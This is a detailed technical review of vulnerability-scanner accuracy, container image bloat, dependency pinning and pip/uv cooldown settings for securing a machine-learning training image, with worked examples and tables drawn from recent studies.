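The error counts seem inconsistent with the averages. Grype's average recall with cdxgen's SBOMs was 21%, which suggests that it missed about four in five vulnerabilities, yet the researchers counted only 5 misses. The averages probably depend heavily on how they scored packages that had no vulnerabilities. Their conclusion that scanners can identify at most 20% of the vulnerabilities present also needs caution, because in the paper's results 20% is roughly the share of packages for which a scan matched the reference list completely, and cdxgen reached almost 40%.

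The pip extension did much better, and the researchers traced its remaining errors to flaws that had different IDs in different databases. It had an advantage because the reference list also came from a pip installation. But pip also installs the example team's packages, so the team should scan the environment inside the finished image rather than the project's source folder.

### Seven scanners on the same images

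Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, compared seven scanners on 48 container images from Docker Hub. (VEX is a format for stating whether a known vulnerability affects a product.) They picked 32 images at random, plus 8 with the highest number of known vulnerabilities and 8 that Docker Hub listed as having none. They had no reference list of the vulnerabilities in each image, so they measured only how much the scanners agreed. They counted two findings as the same if the vulnerability's ID and the component's identifier both matched.

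The totals ranged from 191 findings for Vexy to 18,680 for DepScan, and every scanner reported vulnerabilities in the supposedly clean images. The findings of Grype and Trivy, which can also generate SBOMs, overlapped most, with 69.4% of their combined list in common. The next closest pair, Trivy and the commercial scanner Snyk, shared 37.9%.

Vexy is the reason no finding appeared on all seven lists. It can't scan images, so the researchers gave it SBOMs from Docker's own scanner, and its few findings overlapped very little with those of the other scanners. The other six did have some findings in common, but even the best-matched group of five shared only 3.4% of their combined findings.

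Different IDs for the same flaw explain only a little of this disagreement. One flaw in the template library Jinja, for example, has a CVE number, a GitHub ID and a Snyk ID, so a comparison by ID counts it as three flaws. But CVE numbers made up about 98% of all findings, and when the researchers compared those alone, agreement between Trivy and Grype rose only to 76%.

The choice of database seems to matter more. Scanners that used the same databases tended to give similar results, with a correlation of 0.88. The researchers compared only the names of the databases, not their contents, but earlier work is consistent with their finding. In *A comparative study of vulnerability reporting by software composition analysis tools*, Imtiaz, Thorn and Williams (2021) tested nine tools on a medical-records application. The tools that could scan its Java code reported between 36 and 313 distinct vulnerabilities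 in that code. The researchers checked the differences by hand and named database accuracy as a key reason for them.

### Alerts about code that never runs

Zhou and colleagues applied the reachability rule. They collected 2,414 open-source repositories in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP and made SBOMs from lock files when they could obtain them. They then chose 16 repositories to check more closely, four per language, most with a typical number of alerts for their language.

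Trivy and Grype together reported 113 vulnerabilities in the 16 repositories. If an advisory listed the flawed functions, the researchers searched the repository's code for calls to them. Otherwise they inspected the code by hand. They confirmed 9 of the vulnerabilities, so 92.0% of the findings were false alarms. Ten of the false alarms concerned activesupport, a large Ruby library, and almost all of those ten involved attacks over HTTP. The repository used only a small part of the library and never loaded the vulnerable modules.

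The four Python repositories had 28 alerts, of which 4 were real, all in the music manager beets. This is a small sample, and none of the repositories is a training job. Searching only a repository's own code could also miss a flawed function that another dependency calls, in which case the 92% figure is too high.

The researchers then removed alerts where the code never used the vulnerable functions. This cut the list from 113 to 42 and kept all 9 real vulnerabilities, but the other 33 alerts were still false. The paper gives the reduction in false alarms as 61.9%, but it is 68% by these counts.

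Such filtering is easy to automate for Go, whose vulnerability database lists the affected functions in a structured form. On 12 Go projects, an automated filter reduced 121 alerts to 31. Advisories for other languages usually mention functions only in free text, if at all, so a Python team can't yet rely on the same method.

*CAPE* (Podder, Koscinski and Ray, 2026) found a much lower rate of unreachable flaws in software more like the example team's. The researchers ran Grype on 30 open-source projects, mostly AI applications, and used automated analysis to look for a path from each program's entry points to the affected components. The analysis found no path for 43.3% of 6,138 findings. The average for Python projects was 27.4%. For diffusers, a Python library for image-generation models, the rate was 12.6% of 111 findings.

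The difference from 92% is probably due largely to the criterion. Podder and colleagues dismissed a finding only if they found no path, whereas Zhou and colleagues accepted one only if they could confirm it. Podder and colleagues also applied a stricter test to diffusers, comparing the installed files with the code that each security fix had removed. They found the faulty lines for only 4 of the 111 findings, though for about a quarter of the findings they had no fix to compare with.

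Automated analysis can also wrongly classify code as unreachable. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) tested this on two Python programs, asciinema and Sublist3r. The researchers ran the programs and recorded which functions executed. If a function ran, classifying it as unreachable was an error. One missing link in the map of function calls makes everything below it appear unreachable, so a handful of missing links can determine the results for dozens of functions. Training code that picks functions by name from a configuration file is likely to leave links missing.

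Reachability analysis can reveal missed flaws as well as false alarms. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) identifies 39 Python packages that include a vulnerable compiled library and can reach the flawed function from their Python code. Together, they are downloaded more than 47 million times a month. A reference list made from Python advisories would probably leave out most of these flaws, so a scanner that missed them could still show high recall.

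### Whether an accurate SBOM makes scanners agree

Churakova and colleagues write that they have ruled out SBOM quality as the reason scanners disagree, but Zhou and colleagues report near-perfect agreement between Trivy and Grype when both start from an accurate SBOM. Both studies include these two scanners, so the choice of tools can't explain the conflict.

Churakova and colleagues gave several scanners the same SBOM to test whether different SBOMs were causing the scanners to disagree. Agreement between Trivy and Grype fell from 69.4% to between 2.6% and 10.1%, depending on which tool had made the SBOM. The researchers didn't check whether any of these SBOMs was accurate, so they showed only that sharing an SBOM isn't enough to make scanners agree.

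Grype's findings from scanning the images directly were only 58.9% similar to its findings from scanning the SBOMs it had generated from them. Some information the scanner needs is apparently lost or changed when it writes the SBOM.

Zhou and colleagues checked their SBOMs and found that Syft and Trivy produced identical package lists, which matched the lock files exactly. They give no Jaccard score for the vulnerability findings, and the Python totals don't suggest near-perfect agreement. Grype reported 148 vulnerabilities in the Python repositories and Trivy reported 109. Even if Grype also found all 109, the similarity would be only 74% (109/148), unless Grype counted some flaws twice. The figure for container images is similar. For Rust, the totals of 2,864 and 2,858 allow a similarity of up to 99.8%. Rust and Ruby supplied about 97% of all findings, so any overall score mostly reflects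 those two languages.

*A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools and avoided the problem of inaccurate SBOMs by writing its own. The SBOMs listed package versions taken from 1,000 entries in the OSV database, 250 of them for PyPI. Each entry paired an exact package version with a vulnerability.

| Tool | Recall on PyPI entries | Share of its PyPI findings that are in OSV |
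|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 95% | 67% |
| Trivy | 94% | 72% |
| Dependency-Track | 69% | 66% |

Snyk missed 13 of the 250 PyPI entries and Trivy missed 16, so both scanners found at least 221 of the same entries (88%). Dependency-Track missed 78 with the same input. Scanners given an accurate SBOM can therefore agree closely on Python packages, but they don't always.

| | Churakova and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Mandl and colleagues |
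|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Container images, including system packages | Source repositories, with packages from four languages | Packages from four ecosystems, including PyPI |
| Accuracy of the SBOMs | Not checked | Checked against lock files | Accurate by design |
| Basis for comparing findings | Vulnerability ID and component identifier | Totals, and a statement of near-perfect agreement | Package version and vulnerability ID |

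System packages in container images are the most likely explanation for the conflict. To pick the right advisories for a Debian package, a scanner has to identify the Debian release it came from, and tools may record the package under different names. A Python package normally has one name and one version number, so two scanners are less likely to identify it differently. A test that scored system packages and Python packages separately on the same images could settle the question.

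The software somebody installs can also differ from what the lock file lists. Podder and colleagues found different versions in 6 of 12 JavaScript projects when they installed from lock files alone. The example team is at less risk, because pip's hash-checking mode stops the build if a file doesn't match its listed hash.

### What carries over to pip-audit and Safety

None of these studies tested the accuracy of pip-audit or Safety, and nobody seems to have published an independent test of either. Benedetti and colleagues used pip-audit as their reference standard, so they could not detect its errors, and they acknowledge that it may miss vulnerabilities. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes an experiment that also used pip-audit as a measuring tool, on 400 AI-generated web applications.

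The best indirect evidence on pip-audit comes from Benedetti and colleagues' pip extension. When Grype had an accurate package list, it reported almost the same vulnerabilities as pip-audit, apart from differences in IDs. A team switching between the two tools in 2024 would probably have seen little change for ordinary PyPI packages. But the tools rely on overlapping advisories, so their agreement is weak evidence that either one reports every known vulnerability.

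Mandl and colleagues' results apply less well here. With its OSV option, pip-audit should score close to 100% on their test, because the test's reference list comes from OSV. That score would show that pip-audit matches versions correctly, but not which vulnerabilities are missing from OSV. The test also left out pre-release versions, so it doesn't show how well scanners handle NVIDIA's pre-release build of PyTorch 2.11.

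The reachability results probably apply to pip-audit, since it doesn't check which functions a program calls. Nobody knows the rate of false alarms for a typical training job. The example job accepts no requests from outside, so many flaws in web-server code will be irrelevant to it. Flaws in code that loads weight files or reads the conversations deserve attention first.

There is even less evidence on Safety, because none of the studies examined its private database. Snyk, which also maintains its own data, reported 119 PyPI findings that weren't in OSV. Mandl and colleagues point out that such findings may be real flaws that OSV hasn't recorded yet. However, GitHub's free advisory database produced 320 findings that weren't in OSV, so a high count doesn't show that paid data is better.

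### The cost of a second scanner

Imtiaz and colleagues advise against relying on a single tool, and Churakova and colleagues recommend running several scanners with little overlap. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) reports a larger measurement, in which three scanners produced 80.7 million distinct findings between them and the best single scanner reported 66.9% of these. Running all three therefore leaves about 50% more findings to review than running the best one alone.

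If one scanner reports 200 findings for the example team's image, three together might report 300. At 15 minutes each, the extra 100 would take 25 hours to sort. Some would be real vulnerabilities that the first scanner missed, but a finding that only one scanner reports may be that scanner's mistake. Many security teams are already overloaded. Podder and colleagues cite a survey of 600 professionals in which 63% said they couldn't keep up with the volume of alerts.

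Low overlap with other scanners' results is also a poor reason to choose a scanner. In Churakova and colleagues' test, Vexy's results overlapped least with the others', and it found by far the fewest vulnerabilities.

A second scanner makes more sense for software that the first can't scan. The example team could use pip-audit for Python packages and Trivy or Grype for the image's system packages. The image scanner will report many of the Python flaws again, so the team should merge findings that share an alias before anyone reads them.

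Reachability can help the team decide which alerts to read first. When Podder and colleagues sorted alerts by severity, the first confirmed flaw appeared in 17th place on average. Their ranking moved it to between third and fourth. Some of that improvement comes from the test's design, because they used the same reachability and code evidence to rank alerts and to confirm flaws. Findings that look unreachable should stay on the list, at the bottom, because the analysis may have missed a function call or the next version of the training script may add one.

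## What measurements of real images and package trees found

Scanner errors affect any count of vulnerabilities, but large surveys still give a rough idea of how much vulnerable code comes with a base image. In the largest recent survey, 93.4% of widely used container images had at least one critical vulnerability. Only about 2% of the critical or high-severity findings were in Python packages, which are what pip-audit and Safety scan.

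### The most exposed images on Docker Hub

That survey, *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, began with a list of 12.7 million Docker Hub repositories, each containing the versions of one image. The median repository had 62 downloads, while the top 113 accounted for 60.6% of all downloads. A random sample would therefore have consisted mostly of images that hardly anyone uses.

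The researchers ranked images by exposure, which is an image's own downloads plus those of the images built on it. Alpine, a small Linux distribution, had 11.8 billion downloads of its own, and images based on it added about 71 billion. If an image builds on a chain of several others, its downloads count towards only one of them. The researchers scanned the latest version of each of the 52,895 highest-ranked repositories, which account for 84.7% of all recorded downloads.

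Of these images, 96.3% had at least one known vulnerability. The median image had 885 findings, though a flaw that all three vulnerability scanners reported counts three times. The correlation between downloads and vulnerabilities was −0.01, so popular images were no safer than others. Time since the last update was a better predictor, with a median of 414 vulnerabilities in images updated within the past year and 1,085 in older ones.

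Operating-system packages accounted for 76.9% of the 43.1 million critical and high-severity findings. Images inherit such flaws from the base images they are built on. One flaw in zlib, a compression library, was in 23,013 of the scanned images, and about 1.13 million other images inherited it.

The example team's base image comes from NVIDIA's registry, so the survey doesn't include it. But the image also inherits system packages from Ubuntu, and a scan limited to Python would probably miss most of its known flaws too.

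### Failed scans and false alarms about secrets

The three vulnerability scanners produced very different totals:

| Scanner | Findings | Scans completed | Findings per completed scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grype | 59.1 million | 96.4% | about 1,160 |
| Trivy | 45.0 million | 79.9% | about 1,060 |
| OSV-Scanner | 38.0 million | 94.6% | about 760 |

Trivy's total is 24% lower than Grype's, but most of that gap comes from failed scans. The difference per completed scan is about 8%, assuming that failed scans added no findings and that the images Trivy missed were typical. Four in five of Trivy's error messages were timeouts, because several Trivy processes were waiting for the same cache. The failures also exaggerate how much the scanners disagree, since an unfinished scan can't confirm another scanner's findings.

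A team that scans many images at once could have the same problem. It should give each Trivy process its own cache folder and stop the build if a scan doesn't finish.

The share of images with leaked secrets is much less certain. TruffleHog, a tool that searches for text resembling passwords and keys, flagged 76.9% of the images. The researchers checked a random sample of 1,100 matches by hand and found only three plausible credentials: a service-account key, an SSH host key and an access token in a log file. About 60% of the matches were checksums and operating-system metadata, and most of the rest were test keys, placeholders or examples from documentation.

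At that rate, the 4.9 million matches would include about 13,000 plausible credentials, with a margin of error that ranges from roughly 5,000 to 39,000. The researchers didn't test whether any of the credentials worked or estimate how many images contained one. They cite an earlier study by Dahlmanns and colleagues that found validated secrets in 8.5% of images.

These false alarms make raw matches a poor reason to block a build. The example team can instead search its finished image for the exact registry login and source-code token that its build machine used, because any match for those is a real leak.

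### Packages that require or permit a vulnerable version

The Docker Hub survey counted flaws in software that publishers had already installed. Mahon, Hou and Yao (2025) studied which versions pip could install from PyPI in *PyPitfall*. They collected 616,266 package names and used a tool called johnnydep, which makes pip work out a package's dependencies without installing it. This took 17 days on four machines. The tool failed for 38.6% of the packages, for reasons such as an incompatible Python version or a dependency that no longer existed.

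The remaining 378,573 packages had an average of 2.6 direct dependencies. The researchers compared the allowed versions of all dependencies, direct and transitive, with the affected versions in 67 hand-picked vulnerability records. Let S be the versions of a dependency that a package allows, and V the versions that have a particular flaw:

- The package requires a vulnerable version if every version in S is also in V.
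- The package permits a vulnerable version if S and V overlap but S also includes a safe version.

The researchers found that 4,655 packages (1.2%) required a vulnerable version and another 141,044 (37.3%) permitted one. About 71% of the packages that permitted one did so through urllib3, a library for web requests. One of its flaws, CVE-2023-43804, affects all versions before 1.26.17, as well as versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.5.

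| A package's rule for urllib3 | Result for this flaw |
|---|---|
| `==1.26.5` | Requires a vulnerable version |
| `<1.26.17` | Requires a vulnerable version |
| `>=1.21,<3` | Permits one, but also allows safe versions |
| `>=2.0.6` | Excludes all affected versions |

Running the locking tool again usually solves the third case, because the tool normally picks the newest version that fits. In the first two cases, no lock file can satisfy the package's rule and avoid the flaw, so the team has to upgrade or replace the package that sets the rule. That package may be hard to spot, since the required vulnerable versions were on average about four levels down the dependency tree.

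Permitting an old version is therefore weak evidence that a package is dangerous. A package that sets no version limits on urllib3 permits every vulnerable version, but it also lets the team install the next security fix the day it comes out.

When a team builds on an existing image, an old urllib3 in that image could remain after the Dockerfile adds `datasets`, because pip keeps an installed package if its version meets the requirements. Listing a safe version of urllib3 in the lock file makes pip replace the old one.

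Rules that each allow safe versions can also leave only vulnerable ones when combined. If one package needs `urllib3<2.0.6` and another needs `urllib3>=2.0`, only 2.0.0 to 2.0.5 remain, and all of them are vulnerable. Mahon and colleagues describe combining the rules from every path through the tree, but by their account the program checked only the rule set by the immediate parent. It could therefore have counted this case as permitting the flaw rather than forcing it, or counted a package as permitting a flaw that another rule already excluded. A locking tool considers all the rules at once, so its result is more reliable for a particular project.

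Both totals are probably too low, because the researchers used a short list of vulnerabilities and couldn't resolve some packages. The totals also count a rarely used package the same as PyTorch, so they don't measure the share of real installations at risk.

### Machine-learning containers in 2022 and later

Training images contain a lot of software that no job uses. Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable*, measured this in 15 containers with TensorFlow or PyTorch versions from 2020 to 2022. They ran one job in each container, recorded which files it opened and deleted the rest. Four of their results show the range:

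| Job and image | Size before and after | Removed | Known vulnerabilities before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a language model, PyTorch's image | 8.52 GB, 1.74 GB | 80% | 390, 20 |
| Fine-tuning the same model, NVIDIA's image | 15.10 GB, 3.28 GB | 78% | 1,836, 346 |
| Training an image model, TensorFlow's image | 6.34 GB, 4.04 GB | 36% | 1,612, 425 |
| Serving an image model, TensorFlow's image | 8.43 GB, 3.92 GB | 53% | 887, 8 |

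In 13 of the 15 containers, more than half the contents were unnecessary for the job. The largest unused package was a 2.6 GB copy of PyTorch that Conda had installed. It presumably went unused because the jobs used another copy from pip.

According to the paper's summary, unneeded files increased provisioning time, the time to download and start a container, by up to 370%. That number comes from NVIDIA's image in the table, which took 216 seconds before slimming and 59 seconds afterwards. The full image took 3.7 times as long, an increase of 266%. Slimming the image saves under three minutes per node, which hardly matters in a nine-day run.

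Later evidence on training images is patchier. *Beyond Zero* (Fernandez, Hegde and Smyth, 2024), a talk published by Chainguard, reported one critical and five high-severity vulnerabilities in PyTorch's official runtime image. Chainguard has a commercial interest in comparing that image with its own hardened one. Its *pytorch* page, which includes a Python build from November 2026, lists high and medium vulnerabilities in the hardened image too, in SQLite, Python and Perl.

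*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined the source projects of 52 open language models, rather than their container images, and reported that 75.8% had at least one vulnerable dependency in their configuration. No whole number of projects out of 52 gives that percentage, so it probably covers only the projects with a usable dependency file.

### What removing unneeded packages changes

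Removing packages shortens the scan report but doesn't always make the image safer. In the TensorFlow serving image, 462 of the 887 vulnerabilities belonged to a single package, `linux-libc-dev`, which contains header files for compiling programs that use the Linux kernel. A container runs on the host's kernel, so deleting these files halves the count with little effect on risk.

Some slimming tools also delete the records that scanners use to identify packages, so a later scan may miss a vulnerable library that is still in the image. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their 2022 study by scanning the full image first and then checking which affected files remained after slimming. A team should do the same and keep the full image's SBOM. Removing packages with apt or pip instead of deleting files keeps the records correct.

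A smaller image usually downloads faster, unless it loses the layers it shares with other images. *The Cure is in the Cause* (Zhang, Leitner and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a small web function. The function started in 3.1 seconds from its full 1,085 MB image, because the machine already had the base layers. It took 5.8 seconds to start from a slimmed 49 MB image, because the machine had to download all of it. If the example team's nodes keep NVIDIA's base image between jobs, slimming the whole image could slow them down too. Slimming only the team's own layers avoids this.

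Removing software also reduces the attack surface, which is all the code an attacker could exploit or use. If the image has no download tool or compiler, an intruder has to bring one. The benefit is limited in a training image, because a malicious package can use Python to read files and open connections.

User rights probably matter more. In the Docker Hub survey, 79.1% of images had no dedicated user, so their containers run as root, the administrator account, unless the operator changes this. The survey also found setuid or setgid files in 60.1% of images. Training jobs rarely need these programs, which run with the rights of their owner or group regardless of who starts them. A flaw in one can give an ordinary user root access.

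Unused code inside a library is harder to remove. In *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025) removed it from the 113 compiled libraries that PyTorch used to train a small image model, cutting their total size by 55%. Over 80% of the GPU code sections they removed were for other types of GPU. The smaller libraries shortened a 179-second run by about 4 seconds, mostly because they loaded faster. Removing this code doesn't change a package's name or version, so a scanner that matches versions would still report the same vulnerabilities.

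### When slimming breaks a training job

Slimming a container correctly doesn't change the results of training. In the 2022 study, one model took 13 days to train and reached 66% accuracy in both the full and the slimmed container. But it is hard to know which files a job needs.

Zhang and colleagues tested two slimming tools on Docker Hub's 20 most downloaded application images. Cimplifier worked on only 7 and SlimToolKit on 8. Both tools begin recording file use after the container has started, so they miss files that load during startup, including CUDA libraries. In the 2022 study, an earlier version of SlimToolKit broke containers by deleting GPU libraries.

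Even a complete recording covers only what happened during the test run. A ten-minute test of the example job might never save a checkpoint, restart from one or export the finished model. The job could run for hours and then fail at its first checkpoint because a library is missing. Removing the compiler is also risky, because PyTorch often needs one when it compiles parts of a model during the job. The test should include at least one checkpoint, a restart and the final export.

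Slimming the libraries themselves restricts later changes even more. Zhang and Ali-Eldin compared the GPU functions that PyTorch used to train an image model and a translation model. The two sets had a Jaccard similarity of 12%, so a library slimmed for one model would probably fail on the other. It could also fail on a replacement node with a different type of GPU.

The test run can also leak data. SlimToolKit saves changes made during the test into the new image, and in one case it kept records that the researchers had put in a test database. The example team should test its job with invented customer conversations, because if it used real ones, some could end up in the image.

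For most training teams, the sensible option is to choose a smaller base image and leave out whole packages they know they don't need. This removes less than automated slimming, but the team can undo a mistake by adding one line to the Dockerfile. It also keeps debugging tools, which a file recorder would delete as unused.

### Listed flaws that may not matter to an isolated job

None of these surveys tested whether an attacker could exploit the listed flaws. *chore(findings): opensource/pytorch*, an automated report on the US Defense Department's PyTorch image, lists 33 new findings. One is a low-severity flaw in binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs. The flaw's exploit-prediction score is 0.00020, an estimated 1 in 5,000 chance that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days. The score doesn't account for how a particular team uses binutils, so the risk in a closed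 training job could be even lower.

Denial-of-service flaws, which let an attacker crash or stall a program, made up 32.5% of the vulnerabilities in the study of language-model projects. They are a serious problem for a public chatbot because any user can send it a harmful request. To attack the example job, an attacker would have to hide the harmful input in the conversations or a weight file. The job would probably crash and restart from the last checkpoint, which would waste some hours of GPU time but wouldn't expose the data.

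Some advisories for machine-learning libraries have little to do with security. CVE-2025-55556, for example, covers a bug that makes TensorFlow 2.18.0 produce random results when it compiles one type of layer. This may matter more to researchers who train models with TensorFlow than to their security team.

### Machine-learning libraries with few advisories

A low vulnerability count can be misleading too. Machine-learning packages took up 53% to 97% of the space in the 2022 containers, but most of the listed vulnerabilities were in general-purpose packages. Zhang and colleagues concluded that few vulnerabilities had been reported in machine-learning packages and asked whether researchers had examined them less closely.

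TensorFlow is an exception in their own data. Version 2.6.0 had 218 known vulnerabilities, while PyTorch 1.12.1 had one. The gap probably reflects differences in how hard people searched the two libraries or in their habits about publishing what they found, and almost certainly doesn't mean that PyTorch was 200 times safer.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* found that half of the vulnerabilities in these repositories' dependencies stayed undisclosed for more than 56 months, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general.

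*GPU-Fuzz* (2026) tested the basic mathematical operations of PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle with unusual settings. It found 13 previously unknown bugs, mostly memory errors that gave no warning, which were reported in the projects' public issue trackers. A bug report isn't an advisory, so a team that depends on PyTorch should also read its release notes for memory fixes, even when every scan is clean.

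## What simulations say about pinning and delayed updates

A memory fix in PyTorch protects the example job only after the team installs the version that contains it. With floating versions, each build installs the newest release that a rule such as `>=2.10,<3` allows, so it picks up both fixes and malicious releases automatically. Pinning delays both until someone changes the pin.

Opinion has been split for years on whether pinning or floating versions is better. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) cites a 2020 survey in which most users of npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, preferred floating versions. It also cites a 2023 survey of 17 experts and 134 developers in which pinning ranked among the three best-value safeguards against supply-chain attacks. Supporters of floating versions point out that pins go stale and cause version conflicts. Supporters of pinning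 reply that many accidental flaws are hard to exploit, while malicious code can do damage as soon as it runs.

### A year of npm updates, replayed

He and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by simulation. They took 10,000 packages published on npm and 10,000 other GitHub projects that use npm, all fairly popular and still active. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones, not counting tools that only its developers use.

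For each project, the researchers made a second version of the dependency file, with every direct dependency pinned to an exact version. They then used `--before`, an undocumented npm option that ignores everything published after a chosen date, to work out what npm would have installed from each file on 12 September 2022 and on four later dates, 90 days apart. They left both files unchanged for the whole year.

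| Average per project | Original file | Direct dependencies pinned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating requirements anywhere in the dependency graph | 432.4 | 427.8 | −1% |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.3 | 24.9 | −18% |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.13 | 2.70 | +27% |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 | +47% |
| Packages installed in more than one version | 22.4 | 23.5 | +5% |

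The study uses the first row to measure exposure to malicious releases, because one could enter through any floating requirement. On average, pinning reduced the number of floating requirements by 1% and increased the number of vulnerable dependencies by 27%.

An average hides the difference between small and large projects, so the researchers fitted a regression. For floating requirements, it came out as:

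```text
ln(F + 1) = project effect + date effect
            − 0.519 P + 1.084 ln(S) + 0.084 P ln(S)
```

F is the number of floating requirements, S is the number of packages in the dependency graph, and P is 1 if the direct dependencies are pinned and 0 if they aren't. The project effect covers whatever stays the same about a project all year, and the date effect covers changes that affect every project at once. Pinning changes ln(F) by −0.519 + 0.084 ln(S). It reduces the number of floating requirements by about 23% in a project with 20 packages and by 9% in one with 150, but increases it by 13% in one with 2,000.

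According to He and colleagues, the effect changes sign at 498 packages (the rounded coefficients above give about 480). In their data, 26% of the GitHub projects were at least that large. The number is a point on a fitted curve, so results for projects with 490 and 510 packages shouldn't differ noticeably.

Two choices in the simulation probably exaggerate the number of vulnerable and conflicting packages under pinning. First, nobody updated a pin for a year, which the researchers describe as the conservative case. Second, they pinned each dependency to the lowest version its rule allowed. If a project accepted 1.2.0 or later and was running 1.5.0, the simulation pinned it to 1.2.0, whereas a real team would normally pin the version it was already using. The exposure measure has a different weakness, because it counts openings and treats them all as equally likely targets.

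### How a pin can add floating requirements

Pinning can increase exposure because npm can install several versions of one package side by side. It installs a single shared copy where possible, but adds another if no single version meets the requirements of every package that depends on it.

Suppose a project needs two packages, `report` and `parse`, and `report` needs `parse` 1.4 or later. Each version of `parse` needs three more packages, whose versions float. If the project lets `parse` float, npm installs one copy, version 1.5, for both the project and `report`. If the project pins `parse` to 1.2.0, `report` can't use that copy, so npm also installs 1.5.

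| Requirement | Floating count, nothing pinned | Floating count, direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Project needs `report` | 1 | 0 |
| Project needs `parse` | 1 | 0 |
| `report` needs `parse` | 1 | 1 |
| `parse` 1.5 needs three packages | 3 | 3 |
| `parse` 1.2.0 needs three packages | not installed | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 7 |

The pins removed two floating requirements and added three. The old copy of `parse` may also need older versions of its three packages, or a package that the new copy no longer uses. Either would give an attacker more targets. Large graphs have more shared packages that a pin could split into two copies.

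### Pinning inside 100 chosen packages

A single project has little control over its transitive dependencies, so He and colleagues also simulated pinning by the maintainers of widely used packages. They built a network of 1.57 million npm packages with 7.87 million links between them and simulated attacks on the 1,000 packages whose compromise would reach the most downloads. When every package used floating version ranges, the average attack reached 1.93% of all npm downloads.

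They then assumed that the maintainers of a few well-placed packages pinned their dependencies, reviewed every update and passed on only the harmless ones.

| Packages defended | Reduction if they pin direct dependencies | Reduction if they pin their whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.2% | 51.3% |
| 100 | 30.1% | 75.8% |

Defending 100 packages by ordinary pinning would cut the average reach from 1.93% to about 1.35% of downloads. The figures in the right-hand column require a feature that npm didn't have, which would let a package pass its lock file on to everyone who installs it. All the results are best cases, because the simulated maintainers reviewed updates instantly and never missed an attack. The best packages to defend were popular ones on many dependency paths. Still, paying for reviews of 100 of those seems more realistic than changing the habits of every npm developer.

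### What carries over to a training image

The 498-package threshold doesn't carry over to Python. A Python environment normally holds one version of each package, so a pin can't create a second copy. In the example above, pip would stop with an error because no version of `parse` satisfies both rules. Astral's documentation for its package manager uv shows the same behavior when two parts of a project require different versions of NumPy. Hao He and colleagues expect that in such systems pinning direct dependencies would still reduce exposure only slightly, but wouldn't increase it. Conflicts would create more work, since somebody has to resolve them before the build can continue.

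The warning about partial pinning does apply to the example team. If the team pins exact versions of only its dozen named packages, pip still picks the newest allowed version of every other package they depend on. The study simulated roughly this situation, and the team would have most of the drawbacks of pinning with little of the protection.

A full lock file fixes the versions of transitive dependencies as well as direct ones, and so does a finished container image. *Pinning Is Futile* recommends lock files for applications, although only 44% of the GitHub projects in its data had saved npm's lock file with their code. A training job counts as an application because nobody installs it as a dependency of something else, so the claim in the paper's title doesn't apply to the example team's image.

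A full lock file keeps out every new release, good or bad, until the team regenerates the file. The whole risk comes at that point, because the locking tool looks for the newest versions again.

### Cooldowns in pip and uv

A cooldown reduces that risk by excluding any package version published less than a set time ago, so the locking tool selects the newest version that is old enough.

pip gained this ability in stages. According to ichard26 (2026), in *whats new in pip 26.0*, the January release introduced `--uploaded-prior-to`, which ignores anything uploaded after a given date. Version 26.1 added relative periods, so `P7D` means at least seven days old. Willison tried it three days after publishing version 0.31 of his own package, LLM. He asked for a version at least four days old, and pip installed 0.30.

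Nesbitt explains in a survey of these settings that a fixed date and a relative period serve different purposes. A fixed date makes an old installation repeatable. For security, a team needs a relative period, which moves forward each day and always excludes the newest releases.

In pip's configuration file, a seven-day wait looks like this:

```ini
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P7D
```

The equivalent for uv goes in the project's `pyproject.toml`. The last line exempts the company's private package:

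```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "7 days"
exclude-newer-package = { chat-cleaner = false }
```

uv checks the upload time of each file, so a wheel that somebody adds to an old release also has to wait. It saves the cutoff in its lock file and moves it forward only when it resolves the dependencies again, for example with `--upgrade`. Astral's documentation mentions some limits too. The cooldown doesn't cover packages installed straight from a Git repository, and uv's pip-style commands won't downgrade a package that is already installed. When no version fits, the error message doesn't mention that the cooldown hid the newer ones, which could puzzle an engineer for some time.

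Both tools need the package server to report upload times. PyPI does, but an internal mirror may not. uv treats a file without an upload time as unavailable unless the team exempts the package or the server. pip's documentation says only that its option is ineffective on servers that don't report upload times. For teams that use Artifactory as a mirror, JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* explains how to check that the server's reply includes an `upload-time` field for each file. The example team should run the same check on PyTorch's own server.

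The setting belongs in the machine-wide configuration as well as the project's. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, points out that running `pip install litellm` outside the project folder bypasses the project's cooldown. With a machine-wide setting, though, pip 26.2 may reject an urgent fix that the team has deliberately locked, because, according to Stéphane, it also applies the cutoff when it installs from a `pylock.toml` file. The build that installs the fix then needs `--uploaded-prior-to=P0D`, which sets the wait to zero.

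### The evidence for waiting a week

William Woodruff made the best-known case for cooldowns in November 2025, after reviewing ten supply-chain attacks. In eight of them, less than a week passed between the malicious release and its discovery or removal. He concluded that a 7-day wait would have stopped most of the attacks from reaching users, and that a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one (quoted in insanitybit, 2025, *on dependency cooldowns*).

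Even if these ten cases were a random sample, eight out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 44% to 97%. But they were well-known attacks, so they can't include malicious releases that nobody has noticed yet. The real share that lasts longer than a week is therefore probably higher than two in ten.

Many organisations update quickly enough for a delay to matter. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

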